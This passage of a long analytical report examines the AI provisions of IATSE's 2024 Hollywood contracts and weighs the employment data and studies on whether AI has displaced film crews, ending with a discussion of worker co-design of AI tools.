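These are modest sums, and many freelancers would get nothing. A qualified year now takes 170 days of work, down from 200 before the 2024 deal, according to IATSE's summary. A camera assistant who spends ten weeks on a film for each of five studios works all year without earning a qualified year at any of them. Anyone who collects displacement pay is also removed, for that producer, from the industry's experience roster, which affects who gets hired.

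Experiments are exempt. Under Article 43, an experiment ends when the engineers who developed the equipment stop supervising its use, but the AI sideletter requires only that the test be temporary. A studio could use an AI system on a whole season of a series and call it a test, and the union would have to dispute whether that was temporary.

Crews under the Area Standards Agreement have less protection on AI. The sideletter in IATSE's memorandum includes the duty to negotiate over the impact of AI, except during experiments, but omits the paragraphs on technological change. If a studio uses the same system on productions in Burbank and Atlanta, the Burbank crew is promised notice, retraining and displacement pay, which the Atlanta crew's AI terms do not include.

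### Work sent to outside companies

Article XX(d) of the Basic Agreement covers subcontracting and does not mention AI. Its requirements depend on whether the studios have subcontracted a type of work before. If they have not, a producer must notify IATSE in writing before subcontracting it, and the subcontractor's direct labor costs may not be lower than those in the union contract. A producer that lacks the necessary technology, facilities or equipment is exempt from both conditions. If the studios have subcontracted that type of work before, the producer must meet any requirements already in the local agreements and, since November 1, 2024, must also notify the union in writing.

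The exemption for missing technology could become important, because a studio without a license for a particular video generator might claim that it lacks the technology to make a shot. The union could answer that a subscription, unlike a film laboratory, takes only an afternoon to buy.

The union can ask for the producer's records to check labor costs, and the producer has twenty days to open them. A complaint goes first to a joint committee and, if the committee cannot resolve it, to arbitration. The article sets no fine for failing to give notice, which may help explain why the union has had such trouble getting notices from productions. The Area Standards Agreement applies much the same test in Article 2(B), but disputes go through its ordinary grievance procedure.

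### Training and regular meetings

In Article L(d), the union and the studios agreed that training was the "preferred method" of dealing with the impact of new technology. They promised to convene a committee to design courses in operating AI systems in a worker's current job and in the skills needed to move to another job. The committee had to meet within ninety days of ratification, or by the end of October 2024 at the latest. Arnold said talks on the retraining program began in November, so they may have started slightly late.

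Article L sets no budget for the committee. In place of funding terms, the signed contract has a bracketed drafting note to discuss a "funding mechanism" through two existing training funds. The studios already pay into both. Before the new terms began, one of them, the Contract Services Administration Trust Fund, received 60 cents for most hours that Hollywood employees worked. The rate rose to 63 cents on August 4, 2024, and to 66 cents on August 2, 2026. But that money also pays for safety programs and hiring rosters, and the AMPTP appoints the fund's trustees. If the committee stopped meeting, the union could file a grievance, but an arbitrator would have no specified amount to award.

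Under earlier contracts, the two sides set aside a cent or less per hour to retrain people who had lost work to electronic technology. Article XXVI now also lets them spend the remaining money on other agreed training.

Article L(e) requires two kinds of meeting, but only when the International requests them. Twice a year, the industry as a whole must discuss its use of AI, though only to the extent that the information is already public. Each company must also meet the union every quarter and identify any significant AI technology it uses or intends to use that may affect covered workers. The union may send up to eight people to these company meetings, and they must represent the crafts concerned and sign confidentiality agreements.

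The quarterly meetings are probably the most useful part of Article L for Arnold's new job, because a studio must reveal plans there that no crew member could have noticed. But whoever attends may be unable to tell the locals whose members are affected. A studio also has some freedom to decide which technologies are "significant".

### A worker's own software, legal claims and scans

Film crew members often rent their own equipment to the production for a kit fee. IATSE told members that employees who use their own AI system would negotiate a "kit rental fee". Under a footnote in the contract, the employee and producer instead negotiate "reasonable reimbursement", and only after the producer agrees to use the employee's system. Reimbursement suggests covering a cost, such as a monthly subscription, while a rental fee can also earn the owner some profit. The contract sets no minimum and no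 formula for cases where they cannot agree. The union could bring a claim if a producer agreed to use the system and then refused to negotiate, but not if the producer declined to use it.

Employees also run a legal risk when they use AI, because a generated image may resemble someone's copyrighted work. Under Article L(c)(2)(iv), the producer must pay for the employee's legal defense and cover any liability arising from AI use within the job. To be covered, the employee must disclose the use of AI, follow the policies the producer provided, report any claim immediately, and cooperate in the defense. The protection doesn't apply if gross negligence or willful misconduct was even part of the cause. An assistant editor who pastes a scene into an unapproved chatbot without disclosing it could therefore have to pay for her own lawyer.

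Article L(h) protects crew members' faces and voices. A producer needs a crew member's separately signed consent before scanning either for use in a film, must describe the intended use, and may not make consent a condition of the job. The union must see the consent form before the crew member does.

### Bringing a claim

Article L(f) allows the union to take violations to arbitration, where the arbitrator may award money but may not "prohibit or restrict the use of any AI System" or its output. A studio that breaks the prompt clause can therefore pay damages and still use the images in the finished film.

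Only the union or the producer can bring a grievance, so a member needs the local's support. The local sends a written notice with the relevant clauses, the facts and the remedy it wants, and the producer has fifteen working days to answer. If they cannot settle, the case can go to a conciliation committee and then to arbitration. Under the contract, neither the conciliation committee nor expedited arbitration can decide disputes over technological change, so these go to regular arbitration, where the two sides choose an arbitrator from a panel of eleven and split the fees.

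The deadlines are a serious problem for AI cases. The union has sixty days from the event, or from when it or the employee could reasonably have learned of it, but never more than a year from the event. If an art department uses AI to generate concept art in March 2025 and the director first mentions it in an interview when the film comes out in the summer of 2026, the one-year limit has already passed. Early reports from members therefore matter more than a convincing legal argument, which makes the Editors Guild's reporting form more useful, since members can fill it in anonymously.

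### Four test cases

In the first case, a set designer generates a film's concept art with AI, and the production never hires an illustrator. She remains covered by the contract while she does this. If the images were her own idea, the prompt clause does not apply. If her employer ordered them, the studio can still argue that no employee was displaced, because the film had no illustrator. The union could reply that the clause would be nearly worthless if a studio could avoid it by not hiring an illustrator. The Editors Guild also reads the clause broadly, citing it when it tells members that an employer may not use AI to assign them another classification's work.

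The studio probably has the stronger case on a new film, particularly because the art department has no minimum crew size. But if a returning series had two illustrators last season and has none this season, the union can name two people who would likely have come back. It could also argue that the drop was a technological change that required thirty days' notice.

In the second case, an editor prompts for a visual effect that the studio used to buy from a non-union firm. The prompt clause protects only covered employees from displacement, so it doesn't protect the firm's artists. The editor stays under the union contract and the union gains some work, but she may now be doing a second job for the same pay. She can ask for a consultation, and if the new duties materially change her job, a clause like Article 43 would let the union ask for a higher rate. The outcome would be less clear if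 the firm's artists had recently joined IATSE under a separate contract, since it is uncertain whether "covered employee" would include them.

In the third case, a sound mixer brings her own noise-removal model to set. The producer can refuse it. If the producer accepts, the two must negotiate reimbursement, but the contract doesn't set the amount. The footnote may not apply at all, because noise removal is an old practice and Article L(b) does not affect existing practices. The mixer might prefer that reading. If her software counts as ordinary sound equipment, she can include it in the kit fee she already negotiates, and Article L(g) preserves her existing rights. Either way, she should get the producer's approval in writing, because she could lose the legal protection if she doesn't disclose her use of AI.

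The fourth case, in which a studio buys finished AI footage from an outside company, falls almost entirely outside Article L. No employee wrote a prompt, and the studio may require its editors to cut the footage into the film. The union would have to rely on the subcontracting rules, and the first dispute would be over whether the studio subcontracted any work. Licensing an existing clip of a storm looks like buying stock footage, as studios have always done, but ordering a clip made to match scene 42, with the hero's boat in the storm, looks much more like hiring someone to do crew work.

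If it was subcontracting, the studio owed the union written notice. Whether it owed anything more depends on whether an arbitrator describes the work as visual effects or photography. Studios have bought visual effects from outside firms for decades, but they have not routinely subcontracted the photography of a dramatic scene. Even if the work counts as photography, the rule on labor costs might have little effect, because it appears to compare rates of pay. An AI company that paid one operator the union rate could comply, even though a crew of thirty would once have shot the scene. If the studio bought a finished film from an independent producer in a genuine deal, Article XX would not apply.

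### Praise and criticism

The lawyer Ivy Kagan Bierman considered these terms more developed than those of other guilds and singled out the prompt clause. She had good reason to, because the clause matters especially in a union with so many neighboring crafts. The terms on legal defense and quarterly meetings are also detailed, and the union can enforce them.

Praise from the DGA (2024), the union of film and television directors, is weaker evidence. On June 27, two days after the two sides reached a deal, it applauded IATSE for winning "critical job protections regarding generative artificial intelligence". IATSE didn't release its first summary until the following weekend, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What's in the new IATSE deal* (2024), so the directors were probably congratulating an ally rather than judging the wording.

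Members approved the Basic Agreement with 85.9 percent of the vote and the Area Standards Agreement with 87.2 percent, according to Bleeding Cool, which noted that "more than a few folks" had questioned the AI terms. The result shows little about what members thought of Article L, because the package they voted on also included a 7 percent raise in the first year. The Animation Guild, which is part of IATSE, acknowledged after its separate talks with the studios that its members wanted more focus on generative AI.

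The critics in the Art Directors Guild objected mainly to the lack of a right to refuse, and the contract is clear on that point. The charge of vagueness applies better to the prompt clause. The clause does not define its central word, "displacement", and the first test case depends on whether the word covers a person who was never hired. Vague wording does not always favor the employer, since an arbitrator could adopt the union's broad reading. But a storyboard artist deciding whether to stay in the business cannot count on her union winning that argument.

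When a clause is ambiguous, arbitrators often look at what the two sides said while negotiating it. The sideletter records that Article L came out of "extensive discussions" involving experts on both sides. Arnold chaired the union's AI subcommittee in those talks, so her notes and memory could become evidence of what the prompt clause was meant to do.

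## Displacement and the evidence for it

The prompt clause depends on "displacement", a word that people in the industry use for at least four different events:

1. Software takes over a task. An assistant editor used to log footage by hand, and now a program logs it while she does something else.
2. An employer dismisses a worker. A visual effects company closes its rotoscoping team, and eight artists lose their jobs on the same Friday.
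3. An employer never hires a worker. A film that would once have had three illustrators starts with one.
4. A worker gets fewer paid days. A sound editor still works on every season of a series, but for six weeks instead of nine.

If a studio now hires two fewer illustrators per film, its claim that it hasn't laid anyone off because of AI and the illustrators' claim that AI has displaced them may both be true.

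### Why freelance hiring hides lost work

A film crew disbands when the work ends, so a producer who needs fewer people next time rarely has to dismiss anyone. The *California Film & Television Jobs Program Impact Report*, from an alliance of Hollywood unions called the Entertainment Union Coalition, says crew members "have neither a single employer nor a constant workplace". An illustrator who isn't offered work on a film cannot tell whether the producer used AI, hired somebody else, moved the film abroad or ran out of money. She gets no notice or severance pay, and nobody records the job she didn't get.

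Official statistics miss much of this too. The monthly payroll survey counts a job for each person on an employer's payroll during one pay period of the month, whether that person worked one day or ten. A camera assistant who goes from working 180 days a year to 140 could still appear in the count almost every month. The industry figures in the California Employment Development Department's *Los Angeles-Long Beach-Glendale Metropolitan Division* (2026) also exclude strikers and the self-employed. According to an estimate reported by NAB Amplify, about 29 percent of American arts, design, entertainment and media workers are self-employed or work in a similar way, more than four times the average for all major occupations.

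### How much output would have to grow

The labor an industry needs equals its output multiplied by the labor per unit of output. Suppose studios make 100 series a year and each takes 10,000 hours of crew work, for a total of a million hours. If AI cuts the labor per series by 30 percent, to 7,000 hours, studios would have to make about 143 series a year, or 43 percent more, to provide the same million hours of work.

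If AI removes a fraction *r* of the labor per unit of output, output has to rise by *r*/(1 − *r*) to keep employment level. A 10 percent cut requires 11 percent more output, and a 50 percent cut requires twice the output. In Phil Saunders's example, illustrators lose about 95 percent of their paid work, so studios would need to make twenty times as many films.

This calculation has to be done separately for each craft. If storyboarding takes up 1 percent of a production's hours and AI cuts those hours by 30 percent, the crew as a whole loses only 0.3 percent of its hours, but the storyboard artists would need 43 percent more productions to recover their lost hours.

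The assumption of a 30 percent cut has some support. Visionary Analytics' *Shaping GenAI for a Sustainable and Fair Services Economy* (2026), a study for European employers' groups and unions, cites a Morgan Stanley prediction that generative AI could reduce film and television costs by up to 30 percent, though studios can save money on things other than labor. Actual gains seem to have been much smaller so far. *What AI could mean for film and TV production*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that early uses could raise productivity by single-digit percentages in some cases.

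Output has been falling in Los Angeles. The number of scripted projects shot in the county dropped 31 percent, from 228 in 2022 to 157 in 2024, according to TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024*. The figures came from FilmLA, the region's film permit office. FilmLA also counts shoot days, which fell 46 percent, from 36,792 in 2022 to 19,694 in 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026).

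Reality television has done especially badly. FilmLA's *Encouraging Signs for LA Area Filming* reports 463 reality shoot days in the first quarter of 2026, less than half as many as a year earlier. Filming of all kinds totaled 5,121 shoot days that quarter, up 10.7 percent from the previous quarter, and the Los Angeles Mayor's Office welcomed the rise in *Mayor Bass Lauds Film and TV Production Uptick*. But in the second quarter, on-location production was down 12 percent from a year earlier, according to The New York Sun's *As Film Industry Looks Beyond Hollywood, Los Angeles Feels More Like Detroit*.

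McKinsey projected that spending on original content in the United States as a whole would decline by 2 percent a year, not counting any effect of AI. Spending is an imperfect measure of output, because AI could let studios make more films for the same money. AI could also let them spend the same money on computing instead of crews.

As a rough check, jobs should have fallen faster than output if AI had already made productions much less labor-intensive. In Los Angeles County, average employment in film and sound recording fell by 27 percent between 2022 and 2024, slightly less than the 31 percent fall in scripted projects, according to the *All Employees* series on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, for the employment figures. From 2022 to 2025, jobs fell by 33 percent and shoot days by 46 percent.

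There is no sign of a large labor saving across the whole industry. But the job figures include studio executives and cinema staff, and a small craft could nearly vanish without changing them much. If the county had 800 illustrators and half lost their work, the loss would be less than 1 percent of its film and sound recording jobs.

### The 35 percent fall in production jobs

Hannan's *AI & the Film Industry* (2026), a post on a Duke University blog, said that production jobs fell by over 35 percent from October 2022 to February 2026. This figure matches national data, though a reader could easily take it as local because the sentence before it in the post is about Los Angeles County. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026), American jobs in film and video production fell from 289,100 to 185,200 over the same period, or 36 percent.

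The February figure was preliminary. The fall would be 31 percent using January's figure of 200,200, but December's figure of 186,700 is close to February's, so January may have been the outlier. The starting month matters more, because October 2022 was the highest point in ten years. The fall from February 2020, just before the pandemic shut down filming, is 24 percent.

Film industry employment in Los Angeles County fell 33 percent, from 147,400 jobs in October 2022 to 98,700 in January 2026, according to FRED's seasonally adjusted series, which also counts cinemas and sound recording. The state's unadjusted figure for February was higher, at 103,900, but it fell to 97,400 by April.

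Revisions can also change recent local figures a lot. In December 2025, FRED showed between 111,000 and 114,000 jobs for each month from May to September of that year. After a later revision, the adjusted figures for those months were between 102,900 and 105,300. The earlier figures, which could have suggested that Hollywood was recovering, were several thousand jobs too high.

When the jobs disappeared is more informative than the total:

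| Period | U.S. film and video production | Los Angeles County film and sound recording |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to April 2023, before the strikes | −37,300 | −29,800 |
| April 2023 to February 2024, strikes and partial recovery | −19,000 | −9,800 |
| February 2024 to early 2026 | −47,600 | −9,100 |
| Total | −103,900 | −48,600 |

About 60 percent of the Los Angeles loss came before the writers went on strike in May 2023. AI can explain little of that early loss. When the strike began, ChatGPT was five months old, and Runway's first video model, released early that year, mainly restyled existing footage, according to Kell (2026) in *How AI is becoming Hollywood's newest star*. Illustrators are a possible exception, since image generators were already on sale in 2022.

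The national loss of 47,600 jobs after February 2024 is harder to interpret. OpenAI first showed Sora that month, so AI could have contributed, but so could everything else happening to the industry.

### Streaming, strikes and filming abroad

Otis College (2026), a Los Angeles art school that reports every year on California's creative economy, estimated that film, television and sound employment in Los Angeles County fell by 10 percent in 2025. It blamed much of the recent decline on a boom and bust in streaming. In the years before 2022, streaming companies competed for subscribers by commissioning large numbers of shows. Subscriptions did not cover the cost, so the companies cut their production budgets.

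The 2023 strikes shut down much of the remaining production. National production employment reached a low of 204,100 that October and recovered to 232,800 by February 2024, but it never returned to its pre-strike level. The Bureau of Labor Statistics named the strikes as one cause of the decline.

Filming also moved abroad. Sen. Adam Schiff of California said in his opening remarks at a March 2026 hearing that a third of American films and scripted series were shot internationally in 2022 and 45 percent in 2025 (*Sen. Schiff Leads Hearing on Promoting American Film Production*, Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). If the total number of titles had stayed the same, that shift would have cut the number shot in the United States by about 17 percent. If the total had also fallen by 22 percent, domestic production would have dropped by 36 percent, the same as the fall in jobs. These causes are therefore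 large enough to account for the whole decline without AI, but titles differ greatly in the number of people they employ, so the figures do not prove that AI had no effect.

Loeb testified at the same hearing that members had lost "tens of thousands of jobs" in just a few years, and he blamed foreign tax incentives, according to IATSE's *President Loeb Joins Federal Lawmakers at Hearing to Level Playing Field*. The union's account does not mention AI. Loeb was arguing for a federal tax incentive, so he had a reason to emphasize foreign competition. Even so, his testimony will make it hard for the union to attribute the same job losses to AI in next year's negotiations.

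Some press reports attribute job losses in official figures to AI. Los Angeles lost 6,700 film and sound jobs in the year to May 2026, and *Layoffs hit Hollywood*, an article on the human resources site People Matters, linked the loss to studios' growing use of AI. The state's payroll survey does not collect employers' reasons for changes in their job numbers, so it cannot support that link.

### What exposure studies measure

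Researchers use exposure studies to try to identify the jobs that AI could affect before the effects appear in employment figures. They break an occupation into tasks or abilities, judge which of them AI can handle, and combine the results into a score. A high score means AI could do or assist with much of the work. A union cannot learn from the score whether employers will use AI that way, or whether cheaper production will create enough new work to compensate.

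In its 2023 principles, IATSE promised to "urgently identify" the crafts and locals most at risk. Early the next year, it asked the Block Center at Carnegie Mellon University for help. The center's staff reviewed research and brought together faculty groups on technology, intellectual property and governance, which met several times with union leaders. This work produced a framework for thinking about how AI affects members' roles, which the union could use in negotiations.

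According to the university's description of the project, AI was already affecting almost all job categories, improving some tasks and threatening others. The description gives no exposure scores or job-loss figures for particular crafts. A framework based on existing research and conversations with union leaders can help negotiators decide where to look, but it can't show how many days of work a craft has lost.

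Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), the most detailed attempt to separate AI from other causes, concluded that AI was not responsible for California's recent job losses. It used three measures of exposure to AI and found that employment in the most exposed quarter of creative jobs had grown since ChatGPT's release. Writers, artists and software developers gained jobs, while actors and dancers, who seem less exposed, lost them.

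This is good evidence against a collapse of creative work in general, but weaker evidence about film crews. One of the three measures estimates how much of a job large language models could automate, which matters more to a writer than to a compositor, who combines images into a finished shot. "Artists" also covers many people who never work on a film. A boom in software and online media could easily hide a fall in the number of storyboard artists.

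Otis College also used shift-share analysis to divide California's loss of 114,000 creative jobs into the effects of national employment growth, industry trends and conditions in the state. Suppose a sector has 100 jobs in California and loses 20. If total American employment grew by 4 percent, the sector should have gained four jobs. If the sector shrank by 10 percent nationally, its industry effect is minus 14, the difference between the expected gain of four jobs and a loss of ten. The remaining ten lost jobs are specific to California. Otis College attributed half of the 114,000 lost jobs to industry trends and half to conditions in California.

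The researchers then checked whether California had done worst in the sectors most exposed to AI, and found that it had not. But that check only addresses how California did relative to other states. If studios in Los Angeles, Atlanta and New York all replaced illustrators with AI at the same rate, the method would count the loss as an industry trend. So the study makes a good case that AI does not explain why California did worse than other states, but a weaker case that AI had no effect on film jobs anywhere.

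Canadian studies have similar limits. Statistics Canada (2026) found that a group of cultural industries, including film and video, was potentially more exposed to AI than other sectors. Its index also considers how well AI might complement a job, but the employment data are from 2021, before the current tools existed. Vu and Laghaei (2026), in *The Art in Artificial Intelligence*, put Canada's creative workforce, including people in marketing and cultural heritage, at roughly 690,000. This is the number of people who might feel some effect, not the number displaced.

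### The 2024 forecast

The best-known prediction for the industry comes from CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024). The consulting firm surveyed 300 executives and managers in six entertainment industries in November and December 2023. It combined their expectations with measures of exposure and predicted that generative AI would disrupt 118,500 American jobs in film, television and animation by 2026, or 21.4 percent of the total.

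In this forecast, CVL Economics counted a job as disrupted if AI would affect enough of its tasks for an employer to consolidate, replace or eliminate it. The count could include both an editor who takes over her assistant's work and the assistant who loses his job.

If the forecast meant jobs lost, it was probably too high. American employment in film and sound recording fell from 431,300 in December 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, to 392,000 in November 2025, according to FRED's *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*. That loss of about 39,000 jobs, from all causes, is a third of what CVL Economics expected from AI alone. Production jobs fell by 19 percent between December 2023 and February 2026, close to the forecast's 21.4 percent, but this doesn't confirm the forecast because the strikes, streaming cuts and foreign competition would have reduced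 employment anyway.

The forecast may well have been right if it meant jobs whose tasks would change, but no official statistics measure that. CVL Economics left freelancers out of its total because government data cover them poorly. It expected freelancers to be especially vulnerable and said the real number of displaced jobs was likely to be much higher.

Three-quarters of the managers said generative AI had already supported the elimination, reduction or consolidation of jobs in their divisions. This seems high for late 2023, when many of the tools were about a year old. "Supported" is vague, and some managers may have credited AI with cuts they were making for other reasons.

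The sponsors of these studies had an interest in the results. The Animation Guild's *AI and Animation* says that the guild and three groups representing artists commissioned the CVL Economics survey, which predicted large job losses. These sponsors wanted protection from AI. Otis College, which found no such losses, lists the studio Sony Pictures Entertainment and the foundation of the technology company Snap among the supporters of its annual reports.

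### Sound, editing, art and visual effects

The managers in the CVL Economics survey worried at least as much about sound as about images, the subject of most public argument. Roughly a third expected AI to displace sound editors within three years, and about as many said the same of re-recording mixers, who balance the finished soundtrack, and of broadcast, audio and video technicians. In a 2024 New York Times report, republished by Artdaily as *Will AI upend white collar work?*, a sound editor said that removing background noise from dialogue used to require a trained ear, but that new programs let someone with almost no training do much of it by pressing a few buttons.

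This is one person's account of an automated task, and it does not establish how many editors lost work. It does suggest how they could lose it. A picture editor can clean up the dialogue herself, so the producer can book the sound editor for fewer days. Production sound mixers are safer as long as actors speak on a set.

AI may be reducing the number of assistants in picture editing. Otis College interviewed more than 20 creative professionals in late 2025 and early 2026, and one video editor said, "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore." The editor's employer pointed to AI tools instead.

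Otis College summarized its interviews by saying that AI replaces tasks, not workers, but the editor's story doesn't fit that very well. Perhaps nobody was fired, but an assistant who would have had a job did not get one. Assistants also learn by working beside experienced editors, so the effects could last much longer than a single production.

The surveys measured different effects of AI on illustrators and storyboard artists. Only about 15 percent of the managers in the CVL Economics survey expected AI to displace them. Schomer (2024), reporting on a survey of 150 American media decision-makers the following May, listed concept and storyboard artists among the roles most likely to be affected, but that survey counted any change in how people do the job as an impact. A manager could expect AI to change a storyboard artist's work completely without expecting the artist to lose the job.

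The most specific evidence concerns visual effects. The people Otis College interviewed said AI was reliable at rotoscoping, removing wires from shots, logging footage and enlarging images. It is easy to tell whether these tasks were done correctly, and beginners often do them.

AI can create work in visual effects too. The owner of one effects company told Otis College that a high-profile television production had 15 artists "fixing the AI" and that their wages cancelled out the savings. If that is accurate, AI increased the labor per shot on that production, though Otis College expects the cost of supervising AI to fall.

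### Riggers, stagehands and other physical crafts

A rigger hangs lights, speakers and scenery above a stage or set, checks the load and makes sure that nothing falls on anyone. An image generator can't do any of this, but if a producer uses one to generate a ballroom scene instead of building a ballroom, the production needs no rigger. A study that scores jobs by whether AI can do their tasks would probably rate rigging as safe, which could be badly misleading for film work.

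The same applies to carpenters, grips and drivers, whose jobs depend more on how many scenes producers still film than on whether AI can do physical work. Queen Mary University of London sets out the risks to British crews by department. It groups props, costume, and hair and make-up with visual effects, and lists a "reduced need for on-set professionals" among the risks to this group.

Live events are different because a concert needs a physical stage and people to build it. In Los Angeles County, employment in performing arts, spectator sports and related industries grew from 36,700 in 2014 to 48,000 in 2023, according to LARC's *Entertainment Industry Regional Program Advisory* (2025), a report for the region's community colleges. The California Employment Development Department's more recent count was 45,600 in April 2026, down 7.1 percent from a year earlier.

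Neither figure is very informative about stagehands, since the category includes athletes and performers, and the recent fall is not evidence of an effect from AI. A theatre might use AI to plan its lighting or design a backdrop, which could reduce a designer's hours, but it would still need a crew for the show.

### Productions with published crews and costs

*Hell Grind*, which Higgsfield presented in Cannes in spring 2026, is the clearest case of a film that needed almost no crew. Kell reports that a team of 15 made the 95-minute action film in under three weeks for $500,000. Four-fifths of the money went on computing and the rest, about $100,000, on personnel. AI generated all the performers and images, so the film had no set to light, dress or rig.

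These figures come from a company that sells AI video tools, and they don't show how many people the film displaced, which depends on what would have happened without AI. If Higgsfield would otherwise have hired a crew of 150, most of those people missed out on a job without knowing it. More likely, nobody would have made *Hell Grind* at all, and it displaced no one directly. It could still displace people indirectly if audiences watch films like it instead of films with crews, or if a studio copies the method.

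Kell gives fewer details about three other productions and no crew sizes for any of them. For *Cully Hill Boys*, another 2026 film, Higgsfield licensed the likenesses of four real people for its AI-generated characters. Runway worked with the animator Jeremy Higgins on the series *Mars and Siv*, using AI to add to the production. Runway also made the short film *Rules of Horse…for Dummies* in under two weeks. Without crew sizes or a similar conventional production for comparison, it is impossible to say how much labor AI saved.

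### Company claims and workers' accounts

AI companies tend to promise large savings to investors and continued employment to artists. Higgsfield's co-founder Mahi De Silva told Kell that future films would still need directors, actors, and set and costume designers. Kell also reports that AI startups expect the technology to disrupt almost all the creative work in filmmaking, which would almost certainly eliminate jobs among production crews and visual effects workers. Both claims could be true if each film still employs a costume designer but not the rest of the costume department.

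Albert Lai, who works on media strategy at Google Cloud, similarly argued in TheWrap that AI is best at speeding up workflows, not replacing creative vision (Lai, 2026, *The Real AI Revolution in Hollywood Isn't on Screen*). Much of a post-production budget goes to wages, and Lai also wrote that tools that once required "massive post-production budgets" were now available to almost anyone.

*The Future of Creative Work*, published by the software company Adobe, reports that American job postings for creative professionals rose by 8 percent between September 2025 and April 2026. This is evidence about companies that advertise jobs, such as marketing agencies, but it is weak evidence about film crews, because they usually get work from people who already know them.

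The studios have been more cautious than the AI companies, at least in public. Otis College cites a 2026 letter in which Netflix told shareholders that it was focusing its use of AI on advertising and merchandising. Otis College also reports that Netflix paid $600 million for InterPositive, an AI filmmaking company. A purchase of that size suggests that Netflix plans to use AI in production.

Workers' accounts also have weaknesses. Massey University's *Pilot study shows generative AI use in creative industries impacts entry-level roles* describes ten one-hour interviews in New Zealand with filmmakers, musicians, designers and digital artists. The interviewees worried about losing paid work to AI but could not name a case in which it had happened. This could mean that displacement was rare there, or that people seldom learn why an employer didn't hire them.

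American workers sometimes have a reason to hide their use of AI. One video editor told Otis College about doing so for fear of being "seen as expendable". If AI lets this editor do five days' work in three, the employer may keep paying for five days until someone finds out. A survey of managers about AI would miss the time saved, and the editor would probably not report it to the union either.

Every respondent to an Animation Guild survey wanted a contract rule against using generative AI to replace covered work, Animation Magazine reported. The survey is strong evidence of what animators want, but it can't show how many of them AI has already displaced.

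### Records that IATSE could use

The union's best source is probably the hours employers report to its members' pension and health plans. The Entertainment Union Coalition used these to estimate that the Motion Picture Industry plans, which also cover members of other unions, recorded about 88 million hours in 2024. That was 35 million, or 28 percent, fewer than at the end of 2022. The Washington Times, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that by early 2026 behind-the-camera workers were logging 36 percent fewer hours than in 2022.

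A count of lost hours includes lost days of work that a count of lost jobs misses. The coalition converted the 35 million hours into about 17,000 jobs, or roughly 2,060 hours per job, which is a full-time year. Many freelancers work less than that. If the average were 1,400 hours, the same loss would equal a year's work for 25,000 people. The coalition also wrote that many crew families had lost their health coverage because of the lack of work.

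A drop in total hours could come from AI or from a canceled series, and the underlying records might show which. If IATSE could get the hours by craft, employer and production, it could compare returning series that started using AI with similar ones that did not. Suppose two series each used 6,000 art department hours last season. This season, one adopts an image generator, and its hours fall to 4,200. The other does not, and its hours fall to 5,400 because budgets are tight everywhere. Judging by the second series, the first would have lost about 600 of its 1,800 hours anyway, so AI may explain the other 1,200.

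The comparison would be fair only if the series were the same length and still filmed in the same place. It could also mislead if the producers who adopt AI are the ones already planning the deepest cuts. A few pairs of series would prove little, but forty or fifty might show a pattern that no outside researcher could find.

To count the people producers never hired, the union could ask members who run departments how many crew they requested and how many the producer approved. No government survey records when an art director asks for three illustrators and gets one illustrator and a software subscription. The union could combine these answers with old crew lists, members' reports of AI use and studios' disclosures at the quarterly meetings, although the confidentiality agreements might limit how it used the disclosures.

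Employers and unions run the pension and health plans together, so IATSE might need the employers' agreement to use individual records. It would also have to protect members who admit that AI has made them faster. The research IATSE plans with the Mozilla Foundation could include such a study.

Stagehands, trade show workers and Canadian crews would need separate studies, because the Hollywood plans do not cover most of their work. Films made entirely outside union contracts would not appear in the plans' records. IATSE would have to count those films from release lists and credits, and compare their crews with the crews of union films of similar length and type.

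## Whether crews can shape the tools they use

A union that counts lost hours learns what AI has done only after the work is gone. Arnold wants crews involved much earlier, while companies are still building the tools. Unions in Norway and Sweden tried this in the 1970s and 1980s, and their experience is probably the best evidence on whether it can work.

### Four degrees of worker voice

Labor organizations use "worker voice" for almost any influence that workers have over decisions about their jobs. Suppose a studio wants to use a program that cleans up dialogue recorded on set. The sound crew could have four degrees of influence:

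1. Notice. The studio tells the crew that the program will arrive in March.
2. Consultation. The studio asks the crew for its opinion and then decides as it likes.
3. Co-design. Sound mixers work with the developers while they can still change what the program does.
4. Agreement. The studio cannot use the program until the union accepts it.

The last of these gives a union the most power, but it doesn't ensure that members understand the tools. A union with a veto could block a program that none of its members had examined. Understanding a program doesn't give workers control over its use either. A mixer could spend six months improving one and still be unable to stop the studio from using it to halve her crew.

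IATSE's 2024 contracts mostly provide notice and consultation. Arnold wants crew members to help create AI tools, according to the Hollywood Reporter headline that the Labor Heritage Foundation reposted. Such co-design would not give crews a veto.

Shaping these tools also involves companies that have no contract with IATSE. By July 2026, Hollywood was forming partnerships with AI start-ups, according to Digital Journal's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026). A start-up can decide most of what a program does before any studio buys the program. To include mixers in development, the union would need the start-up's cooperation, or a studio willing to make their involvement a condition of the purchase.

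### What the AFL-CIO asks for

The AFL-CIO, which represents nearly 15 million workers according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025), published eight principles on AI on October 15, 2025, covering topics from surveillance and copyright to civil rights. The fifth, in the AFL-CIO's *Introduction* to the document, is to "institutionalize worker voice within AI R&D". The federation argues that developers often leave workers out, even though workers often end up using the technology and know better than a distant engineer what the job needs.

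Under that heading, the AFL-CIO specifically asks only that governments require worker and union participation in the AI research they fund. That could affect a university laboratory with a federal grant but not a privately funded video start-up, and private companies make most of the AI tools that film crews encounter. Another principle calls for employers and unions to develop technology together but includes no way to make them do so.

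The principles are not binding until a legislature or an employer adopts them. Chrissy Lynch, who co-chairs an AI task force for the AFL-CIO's state branches, called them "a clear road map" for legislatures and employers in the federation's press release.

Arnold wrote in her winter 2026 column for IATSE Local 695 that she, Loeb, Holtgrewe and the union's political director, Tyler McIntosh, contributed their views to the document through a coalition of professional unions. Their comments focused on copyright, the subject of the third principle. Co-design seems to have become a priority for the union more recently, or at least a more public one.

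### The argument for co-design

The argument is that crews know things about their work that software designers do not, so tools that draw on this knowledge are better, and better tools protect the crews who use them.

There is little reason to doubt the first step, because designers often start from an official job description, which may leave out much of what people do. In *Worker Participation in Technological Change*, Howard and Schneider quote a designer who called the result "automating a fiction". For example, a scheduling program built from call sheets, the daily timetables that productions issue, might allow ten minutes to move the camera from a kitchen to a staircase, when the grips know the move takes forty because the crane doesn't fit through the door.

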